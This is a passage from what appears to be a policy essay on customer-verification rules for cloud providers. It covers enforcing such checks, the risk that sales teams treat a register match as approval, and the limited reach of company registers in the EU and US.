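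Making the check compulsory would help only if somebody enforced it. As Egan and Heim recount, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits of companies' customer checks, which could help enforce the rule without many more officials.

A more serious objection is false confidence. A sales team under pressure could treat a match as approval and skip the questions about money and parent companies, leaving the provider worse off than if it had never searched. Careful wording would reduce this risk. The answer could read "same as the company's own report" instead of "verified", and the rules could state that a match doesn't satisfy the provider's duty to investigate. The Social Security Administration already forbids users to advertise its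 service as identity verification.

Access to a register of people would also do little to help with the headquarters test, and better wording can't fix that. In the EU, access would still be useful because the registers cover most companies. In the United States, a new service would cover only the roughly 20,000 foreign companies that still report. Congress could do more for cloud providers by also requiring those companies to name their ultimate parents and letting providers see the names.
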